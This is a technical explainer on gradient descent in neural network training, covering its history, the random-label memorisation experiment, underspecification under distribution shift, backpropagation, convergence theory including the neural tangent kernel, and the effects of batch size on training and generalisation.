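# Gradient descent in neural network training, and how it shapes generalisation

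## What training a neural network means, and why generalisation needs explaining

Gradient descent lowers the value of a function by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Almost every neural network in use today was trained with this method or a close variant. The function measures how wrong the network is on a set of examples, and each step slightly changes the numbers inside the network. Training uses only examples that have already been collected, but people want the finished network to work on new inputs. Researchers can only partly explain why low error on the training examples so often leads to low error on new ones.

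### Networks, losses and steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input x, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers and how they connect, stays fixed during training. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters together, and f_θ(x) stands for the network's output.

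Training data consist of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output or label yᵢ. The loss is a single number for the network's error on them:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ scores the error on one example. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter, and one step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η the learning rate, or step size. Training has to start somewhere, and the initialisation is usually a set of small random numbers that depends on a random seed. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step is expensive, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch: with 50,000 examples and batches of 100, that is 500 steps. Test data are examples that the training process never touches. Performance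 on them is the usual measure of generalisation.

Developers train a language model in stages, which all change the weights by gradient steps but differ in where the examples and the error signal come from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a reward, and the update raises the probability of outputs that scored well. The reward may come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check such as a program's test suite.

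### From orbits to networks

Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, traces the basic step of gradient descent to a note by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy dated 18 October 1847. Cauchy wanted to compute the orbits of heavenly bodies from systems of equations in six unknowns, which often could not be solved by the standard technique of eliminating one unknown after another. He proposed reducing a function u that is never negative and equals zero at the solution. If X, Y, Z, … are the derivatives of u with respect to its variables, then moving each variable by −θ times its derivative (Cauchy's θ is the modern η) changes u by approximately −θ(X² + Y² + Z² + …). That quantity is negative, so a small enough step lowers u. For several simultaneous equations, he suggested minimising the sum of their squares, which is a form of squared-error loss.

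Cauchy was not rigorous about convergence. He asserted that the decreasing values would converge to a minimum and promised a fuller paper, which, as far as Lemaréchal can tell, does not exist. A sum of squares can also have a local minimum above zero, where the method stops without solving the equations.

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed that an iterative procedure of this kind can converge even when every measurement is noisy, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Training on random batches grew out of their result. Multi-layer networks still needed an efficient way to compute the gradient for every weight. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, provided one. None of this work explained why a network with a low training loss should perform well on new data.

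### The random-label experiment

Classical statistics gives a reason to expect large neural networks to generalise badly. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with distinct horizontal positions, even if the points are pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial has captured a real pattern. Image classifiers often have far more parameters than training images. By this reasoning they should overfit, which means doing well on the training set and badly on new images.

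Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this worry in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained standard networks on the real data, then trained networks with the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". The accuracies below, in per cent, are for networks trained without any explicit method to prevent overfitting.

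| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
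| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, an architecture designed for images. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network, batch by batch, to steady the training.)

Test accuracy on random labels is ten per cent, the same as guessing, because there was nothing to learn. Surprisingly, the networks still memorised 50,000 random labels almost without error, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. They also memorised the labels when the images were replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not retuned any settings for the task.

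They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any values assigned to n distinct points in d dimensions.

1. Choose a direction a (d weights) along which all the points have different positions, and number the points so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Place n thresholds between them (n weights), so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ, and let hidden unit j output max(0, x − bⱼ).
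3. The first point now activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and so on. Choose the n output weights in that order: each new point brings in one new unit, whose weight can correct the output there without disturbing the earlier points.

The formula gives 102,352 weights for 50,000 images of the size used in the experiment (28 × 28 pixels in three colours). The smallest network in the table had more than ten times as many.

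The experiment rules out any explanation of good generalisation based only on the architecture, the parameter count or the training settings. These were the same in both runs, yet the small Inception network scored 85.75% in one and 9.78% in the other. In particular, limited capacity cannot be the explanation, because the network had enough capacity to memorise everything in both runs.

The same argument disables some respectable theory. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class H of functions can match random labels σᵢ = ±1 on the training inputs:

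R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

When this number is small, theory guarantees that training and test error are close. The number cannot exceed 1 for functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and networks that fit random labels drive it towards 1, where the guarantee no longer limits the test error. Uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can affect the result. It depends on the training algorithm but not on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

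Explicit regularisation, meaning the techniques engineers add to reduce overfitting, does not fully explain why networks generalise, because they also generalise without it. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and data augmentation trains on altered copies of the images. With both, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set, about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, removing all explicit regularisation lowered accuracy substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would score only 0.1%. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels, so regularisation can restrict what a particular network memorises.

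Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, draw the lesson that one may be able to deduce "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. This applies when one knows nothing else, and the experiment leaves open explanations that involve the data and the training procedure together, since a network that can memorise need not do so when the labels follow a pattern. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted instead of jumping to chance. The same network had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the noise.

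The experiment also does not show that the optimiser is responsible for good generalisation. The three-layer plain network has slightly more parameters than the small Inception network and fits both sets of labels as perfectly, yet it scores 33 points lower on real test images, so architecture clearly matters. Zhang and colleagues suggested SGD as a likely contributor because, in linear models, it converges to one of the infinitely many solutions that fit the data.

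*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the updated version of the paper, compares deep networks with the Perceptron, a linear classifier from 1958 that learns by a form of SGD. In the 1960s theorists proved that the Perceptron generalises if some linear rule labels all the data correctly. Deep networks have no such theorem, and after four years of tighter bounds and new experiments, Zhang and colleagues still judged a full mathematical account to be out of reach.

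### New data from the same source, and from a different one

The test images in these experiments came from the same collection as the training images. Theory usually defines generalisation this way, as performance on new examples from the process that generated the training set. In practice, the data a network receives often comes from a different process. A hospital might buy a new camera, or people might phrase their questions in ways that were rare in the training text. This is called distribution shift. Even if we know exactly why a network does well on new data from the same process, we may not know what it will do when the process changes.

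Two networks can have almost the same accuracy on the training source and very different accuracies on another source. If they give the same answers except on some set of inputs A, and the training source produces inputs from A with probability 0.001, their expected accuracies on that source differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even a well-designed test set from the same source will barely show the difference. But if a new source draws half its inputs from A, the accuracies can differ by 50 points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because the training objective estimates error on the training source and so leaves performance elsewhere undetermined.

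D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example with only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that combination. For example, β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days and β = 2.3 per day with D = half a day both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard formula for the peak share of the population infected at once, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), gives 40% for the first pair and under 1% for the second.

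The loss on the early data is practically the same for all pairs that share a growth rate. These pairs form a curve, and the gradient has almost no component along it, so gradient descent stops about where it first meets the curve, which depends on the starting point. D'Amour and colleagues varied the initial value of D and got a wide range of forecasts from the same data. They use the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

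Large networks behave similarly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model pretrained by filling in missing words, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and the same training data (MNLI), and differed only in the initial weights of the small final classifier and the order of the examples. On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

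The 100 models were then tested on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes, it follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of that type, the models scored from 0% to 66.2%.

Guessing gives 50% on this test, so even the best run learned the grammar only partly. The models also behaved fairly consistently in five of the test's six broad categories. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that training is about equally likely to reach, but their data could not confirm this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports some later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that handled word order and the runs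 that used the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss.

The same pattern appears with images, though the spread is smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On standard ImageNet test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's rank on the clean images poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. Underspecification does not explain most of the lost accuracy, since all the copies shared a drop of about 56 points that no choice of seed would have avoided.

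Some shared failures have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for that source has to use it, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen this reliance. When the problem is underspecified, by contrast, a model that still works when the data shift may fit the training source just as well as one that does not. Which one training produces can then depend on choices that engineers make for convenience, such as the initialisation or the schedule of step sizes.

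## How the gradient is computed and how one step changes the network

Each gradient step requires the loss's rate of change with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. Estimating them by changing one weight slightly at a time, rerunning the network and measuring the change in loss would take about 1.65 million extra runs per step for the small Inception network in the random-label experiment.

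### Backpropagation

In layer l, W_l is the matrix of weights, z_l = W_l h_{l−1} are the weighted sums and h_l = σ(z_l) are the outputs, where σ is the layer's nonlinear function and h₀ is the input. Computing the gradient for one example takes three operations.

1. Forward pass: feed the input through the layers in order, compute the loss, and keep every z_l and h_l in memory.
2. Error at the output: differentiate the loss with respect to the last layer's z. With half the squared error as the loss and no nonlinearity at the output, this derivative is the prediction minus the label. Call it δ for that layer.
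3. Backward pass: go from the last layer to the first. At each layer, the gradient for the weights is δ_l h_{l−1}ᵀ, the error times the stored input. The error for the layer before is δ_{l−1} = (W_lᵀ δ_l) ⊙ σ′(z_{l−1}), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Both formulas apply the chain rule. A weight affects the loss only through its own layer's z, so δ_l contains everything the later layers contribute. The algorithm computes δ_l once and reuses it for all the weights in earlier layers. For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 where z is positive and 0 where it is negative. The derivative does not exist at zero, so software uses a fixed value there.

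The chain rule expresses the gradient as a product of matrices, which can be multiplied starting from either end. Starting from the loss takes less computation because the loss is a single number, so every step multiplies a vector by a matrix. If the calculation starts from the weights instead, it multiplies matrices by matrices, and the work grows with the number of weights. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that working backwards is more efficient when a function has more inputs than outputs. Training is an extreme case, with millions or billions of weights as inputs and one loss as output.

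In the forward pass, each layer needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two per layer, one for the weight gradient and one to pass the error to the layer below, so the whole gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes. For functions in general, the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives an upper bound of six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, with two to three times being typical. In its timing test on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, the reverse method took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, while estimating the gradient by changing the variables one at a time took 28.6 times as long. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle.

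The backward pass needs values from the forward pass, so training uses extra memory to store them. Checkpointing reduces this memory use by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest. Seppo Linnainmaa published the reverse method in 1970, and several people rediscovered it before the 1986 work that made it famous.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a network with one hidden unit, which predicts f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x). It is trained on a single input, x = 1, with label y = 2. The loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at 1.

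In the forward pass, the hidden unit outputs 1, the prediction is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. In the backward pass, the error at the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient for w₂ is this error times the hidden unit's output, which gives −1. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂ = 1, the active ReLU's slope of 1 and the input x = 1, which also gives −1. A step with η = 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1. The new prediction is 1.21 and the new loss is ½(0.79)² ≈ 0.312.

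If the gradient had stayed constant during the step, the loss would have fallen by η times the squared length of the gradient, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, to 0.3. It fell slightly less because the loss surface is curved, so the gradient changed during the step.

Repeated steps bring both weights to √2 ≈ 1.414, where the loss is zero. Every other positive pair with w₁w₂ = 2, such as (1, 2) or (4, ½), also fits the example perfectly. All these pairs give the same function, 2·max(0, x), so, unlike in the BERT runs, the choice among them does not affect the output on new inputs.

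Gradient descent can also fail on this network. If w₁ starts at −1, the hidden unit outputs zero, so both gradients are zero and the loss stays at 2. More hidden units make this less likely. If ten units start with random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten are inactive on the example is 1 in 1,024.

### How large a step can be

Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, derive a safe step size from a bound on the curvature. Suppose that moving a distance d through the space of weights changes the gradient by at most L·d. (L without an argument is this bound, and L(θ) is still the loss.) Then for any two settings θ and θ′,

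L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first two terms on the right are the straight-line prediction, and the third is the most that curvature can add to it. Substituting the gradient step θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ) gives the descent lemma:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

When η is below 2/L, every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2L).

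A one-dimensional bowl with constant curvature c shows why the threshold lies there. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If η exceeds 2/c, this factor is below −1, so each step lands on the opposite side of the bottom, farther from it than before.

Neural networks rarely have a single L that holds everywhere. In the two-weight network, the largest curvature at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂², which is 4 at (√2, √2) and 16.25 at (4, ½). The limit on the step size is therefore 0.5 near the first solution and about 0.12 near the second. For this reason, the lemma applies only within a region around the training path. In practice, networks often train successfully with larger steps than the lemma allows.

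Gradient descent is slow when curvature differs greatly between directions. For example, the loss ½(100a² + b²) is a hundred times more curved along a than along b, and η must be below 0.02 to keep a from diverging. With η = 0.01, one step removes the error in a completely, but the error in b shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Raising η to 0.021 to speed up b multiplies a by −1.1 at each step, so training diverges.

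Newton's method removes the imbalance by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For the small Inception network, that matrix has about 2.7 trillion entries.

### Why a non-convex loss can still reach zero

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every minimum of a convex function is global, so going downhill cannot lead to a minimum that is only local. The two-weight loss is not convex, because it is zero at (1, 2) and (2, 1) but about 0.03 at their midpoint (1.5, 1.5), where the prediction is 2.25.

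Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that the loss is usually not convex, even in a tiny neighbourhood of a solution. With p parameters and n < p equations to satisfy, the perfect solutions generally form a surface of dimension p − n. This surface is usually curved, so a straight line between two nearby solutions leaves it and passes through points with higher loss. Any explanation of why training succeeds therefore needs a property other than convexity.

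Part of the explanation is that bad local minima may be rare. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum only if the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle. If the sign of the curvature in each of 1,000 directions were decided by an independent coin toss, almost every such point would be a saddle. This is a crude model of real losses, but Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued from statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments that saddles are the main obstacle in high dimensions. The plateaus around saddles can slow training so much that it appears to have reached a local minimum.

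Dropping the ReLU from the two-weight network gives the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)², which has a saddle at the origin. Moving away from the origin lowers the loss if the weights have equal signs and raises it if they have opposite signs. From (1, −1), gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin. This happens only from starting points on the line w₁ = −w₂, and a random start has zero probability of lying on it. Jason Lee and colleagues proved a more general result in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). If every saddle has at least one direction of strictly negative curvature, gradient descent from a random start with small enough steps almost surely does not converge to any of them. It converges to a local minimum instead, unless the loss decreases without bound.

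The theorem doesn't limit how long the escape takes, and its assumption fails for deep networks. For example, with three weights, the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 2)² has no curvature at the origin, because every second derivative there is zero. Such a saddle is called non-strict. In its review of earlier work, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) traces the general result to a 2016 paper, which showed that linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but deeper ones also have non-strict saddles.

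If all the weights start at 0.01 and time is measured as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the weights take about 2 units to reach 0.5 in the two-weight version and about 49 in the three-weight version. If they start at 0.001, the times are about 3 and 499. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the same scaling holds for deep networks with smooth nonlinear activations. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at normal scale, the escape time grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2 and like 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. Total depth affects only the constant factors. Their result applies to gradient flow and requires the labels to have some linear correlation with the inputs.

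A loss can be practically impossible to minimise even if it has no bad local minima. The standard example is parity, where the network must report whether an unknown subset of n input bits contains an odd number of ones. A modest network can represent any parity function, but gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct.

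Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied this in tree tensor networks, a simplified model that multiplies signals together along the branches of a tree. They proved that, for every target the model can represent, including parity, some path leads from every imperfect setting to a lower loss without going uphill. For parity, however, the loss around a half-learned solution is flat to an order that grows in proportion to n. A downhill path is little use to gradient descent if the slope is too small to follow. Ordinary tasks must therefore have some structure that parity lacks, and an explanation of training that works equally well for any target must be incomplete.

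### From slopes to convergence

A different condition does give a guarantee with a speed. A loss whose minimum is zero satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality, with constant μ > 0, if

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ)

This means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is small, which rules out saddles and bad local minima in the region where the inequality holds. It does not require convexity. Combined with the descent lemma at η = 1/L, it gives

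L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − μ/L) L(θ_t)

so the loss shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

For the two-weight network with an active hidden unit, the two sides of the inequality are equal: ½‖∇L(θ)‖² = (w₁² + w₂²) L(θ). The weights start at (1, 1) and only grow, so μ = 2 works for the whole run.

The same calculation works for larger networks. Collect the outputs on the n training examples in a vector Z and the labels in Y, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs, with one row per example and one column per parameter. The chain rule gives ∇L(θ) = Jᵀ(Z − Y), so a gradient step changes the weights by −ηJᵀ(Z − Y). To first order, the outputs change by J times that:

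Z_new ≈ Z − η JJᵀ(Z − Y)

The n × n matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of their output gradients, which measures how strongly an error on example j moves the output on example i.

The same formula applies to inputs outside the training set. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the kernel value between x = 1 and itself is 2, so the first step should raise the output at x = 1 by about 0.2; it actually rises by 0.21. The kernel value between x = 3 and x = 1 is 6, and the output at x = 3 rises by 0.63, from 3 to 3.63, although x = 3 is not in the training set. At x = −1 the hidden unit is inactive, so the output does not change. How a step affects an unseen input therefore depends on whether that input shares active weights with the training example.

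The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel K also serves as the PŁ constant μ, because ½‖∇L(θ)‖² = ½(Z − Y)ᵀK(Z − Y). If there are more examples than parameters, that eigenvalue is always zero and this guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that, with more parameters than examples, the eigenvalue is zero only on a small set of parameter settings, which shrinks as parameters are added. If μ stays positive in a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a perfect solution and gradient descent converges to it.

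This description is less accurate for very large models, because their training sets are also very large and a perfect fit may not exist. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, until engineers stop training, such models still behave as if they were overparameterised.

### The theorem for very wide networks

To prove convergence this way, one must show that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays away from zero while the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and found that making the network very wide solves this problem if the weights are scaled suitably. As the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the randomness in the initial kernel averages out and K approaches a fixed matrix that depends on the architecture and initialisation. In this limit, K also stays constant during training. Each weight moves very little, but so many of them move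 that the output still changes by the required amount.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a version for finite width. They took a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units, fixed its output weights at random signs and trained the first layer. The inputs have length one and no two are parallel, and the labels are bounded. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel and δ an allowed probability of failure. If m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and η is at most of order λ₀/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ the outputs Z_k after k steps satisfy

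‖Z_k − Y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k ‖Z₀ − Y‖²

The proof is a loop of three facts:

- While K stays close to its initial value, the error shrinks geometrically.
- Because the error shrinks so fast, the total distance that any hidden unit's weights travel is small, of order 1/√m.
- Units that move so little rarely switch between active and inactive on any training example, and K depends only on these on-off patterns, so it stays close to its initial value.

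In experiments on 1,000 random points with random labels, wider networks converged faster, had fewer changes in their activation patterns and stayed closer to their starting weights, as the proof predicts.

The required width is far larger than the widths used in practice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, whereas the one-hidden-layer network in the random-label experiment fitted those images with 1.2 million parameters. Du and colleagues used simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width. According to Min and colleagues, the widths needed for deep networks often grow exponentially with depth.

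The theorem also holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so it explains why the network fits the training set but not why it is accurate on new data.

### Where the kernel account fails

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network gives nearly the same answers on new inputs as kernel regression with the NTK. If the network's initial outputs are close to zero, the prediction for a new input x′ is k(x′)ᵀK⁻¹Y, where k(x′) lists the kernel values between x′ and the training inputs. In this limit, called the kernel regime, the prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels. The architecture and the initialisation determine which inputs count as similar before the network has seen any data.

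Practical networks develop useful features during training, whereas networks in the kernel regime hardly do. A feature is a hidden unit's output, which might represent the presence of an edge in an image. Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, although the units' combined change still affects the output. Ordinary training can also change the kernel, as in the two-weight network, where the kernel value doubles from 2 to 4 as the weights move from (1, 1) to (√2, √2). Min and colleagues report that models trained in the kernel regime fail to learn good features and generalise poorly in practice.

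Furman and colleagues give a more abstract reason to doubt the kernel description. A kernel predictor is a sum over training examples, so evaluating it takes about as much computation as learning it. Functions like parity are slow to learn but quick to evaluate, and a kernel predictor cannot represent them in a form that keeps evaluation quick. Neural networks can, so the kernel description leaves out part of what makes them difficult to train.

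Features can change substantially even at infinite width if the initial weights are scaled differently, as in Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation. Convergence is harder to prove when features change, because K then changes with the weights. Some proofs exist for linear networks, where certain quantities stay constant under gradient flow. In the two-weight network without the ReLU, for example, w₁² − w₂² never changes. The kernel value w₁² + w₂² is always at least |w₁² − w₂²|, so the loss falls to zero at an exponential rate from any start with |w₁| ≠ |w₂|. Other proofs cover deep networks with suitably normalised weights and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Min and colleagues describe convergence results outside the kernel regime as still quite limited.

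## Training on small random batches

The descent lemma and the convergence proofs assume that every step uses the gradient over all the training data. In practice each step uses a small random batch, so its direction is partly wrong. Many researchers came to suspect that these errors are why neural networks generalise.

### What a batch estimates

Let G = ∇L(θ) be the gradient over all the data, and let g be the average gradient of B examples chosen at random. Every example is equally likely to enter the batch, so the average of g over all possible batches is exactly G, which makes g an unbiased estimate of G.

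The error in the batch gradient g depends on how much the gradients of individual examples vary. If their covariance matrix is Σ and the batch contains B independently drawn examples, then g has covariance Σ/B. The typical length of the error is √(tr(Σ)/B), where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the single-example gradient's components. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical error.

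Suppose a network has one weight, and the gradient is 3 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The true gradient is 1 and the variance is 4. With one example per batch, the typical error is 2 and half of all steps go the wrong way. With four examples, the typical error is 1 and only one step in 16 goes the wrong way, because all four gradients would have to be −1.

On a training set of 50,000 images, one full-batch step takes as much computation as about 390 steps with 128 images each. The full-batch step has no sampling error, but it updates the weights only once, and the gradient changes as soon as the weights do.

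### When larger batches stop saving steps

A noisy step has to be short, because a long step in a wrong direction can raise the loss. A larger batch allows a longer step, but only up to a point, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated. Averaged over random batches, the loss after a step of size η is approximately

E[L(θ − ηg)] ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

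where H is the Hessian. In the term −η|G|² the noise averages out. It remains in the curvature term, because a random movement to either side of a valley floor raises the loss. With the best possible η, the loss falls by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

and ΔL_max is the decrease that the exact gradient would give. The Hessian is costly to work with, so McCandlish and colleagues usually assumed that the loss curves equally in all directions. H then cancels, which leaves the simple noise scale:

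B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

This is the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the one-weight example it equals 4.

When the batch size equals the noise scale, each step achieves half the maximum decrease in loss. At a tenth of that size, a step achieves 9% of the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to 17%, so training needs only slightly more than half as many steps, and total computation rises only slightly. At ten times the noise scale, a step achieves 91% of the maximum, and doubling the batch adds only four percentage points.

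For a whole training run, the same reasoning gives S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) steps and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit) examples. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, and B_crit = E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. If a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000 and the trade-off looks like this:

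| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with critical batch sizes, which they measured by training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The two agreed to within about a factor of ten across tasks whose critical sizes ranged from 20 images to over 10 million observations. The smallest was for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, and the largest, which is only a lower bound, was for agents that play the video game Dota 2. The critical size typically grew tenfold or more during a run. As the loss falls, the average gradient shrinks, while the gradients for individual examples may differ from one another as much as before.

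The simple formula does much worse on recent language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained several copies of the model from each of many saved points in a training run, using different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller ones. For both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

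Merrill and colleagues point to two assumptions in the derivation that fail for these models. The loss does not curve equally in all directions, and developers train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, instead of plain SGD. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes for Adam than for SGD, although tr(Σ)/|G|² has no term for the optimiser.

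Engineers can instead estimate the critical batch with a rule fitted to training runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a rule that puts it at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. That gives about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and about 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion.

### The large-batch generalisation gap

Batch noise is also claimed to lead to solutions that work better on new data. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) reported that networks trained with large batches lost up to 5% in test performance, and linked this drop to sharper minima. In their slides on the work, *Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017), Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues say they trained with Adam at increasing batch sizes and ran each method until training made no measurable progress. Large batches therefore did not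 seem to do worse simply because training had stopped too early.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) found that, at a fixed learning rate, an intermediate batch size gives the best test accuracy. It proposed that this happens because noise drives the weights towards better minima.

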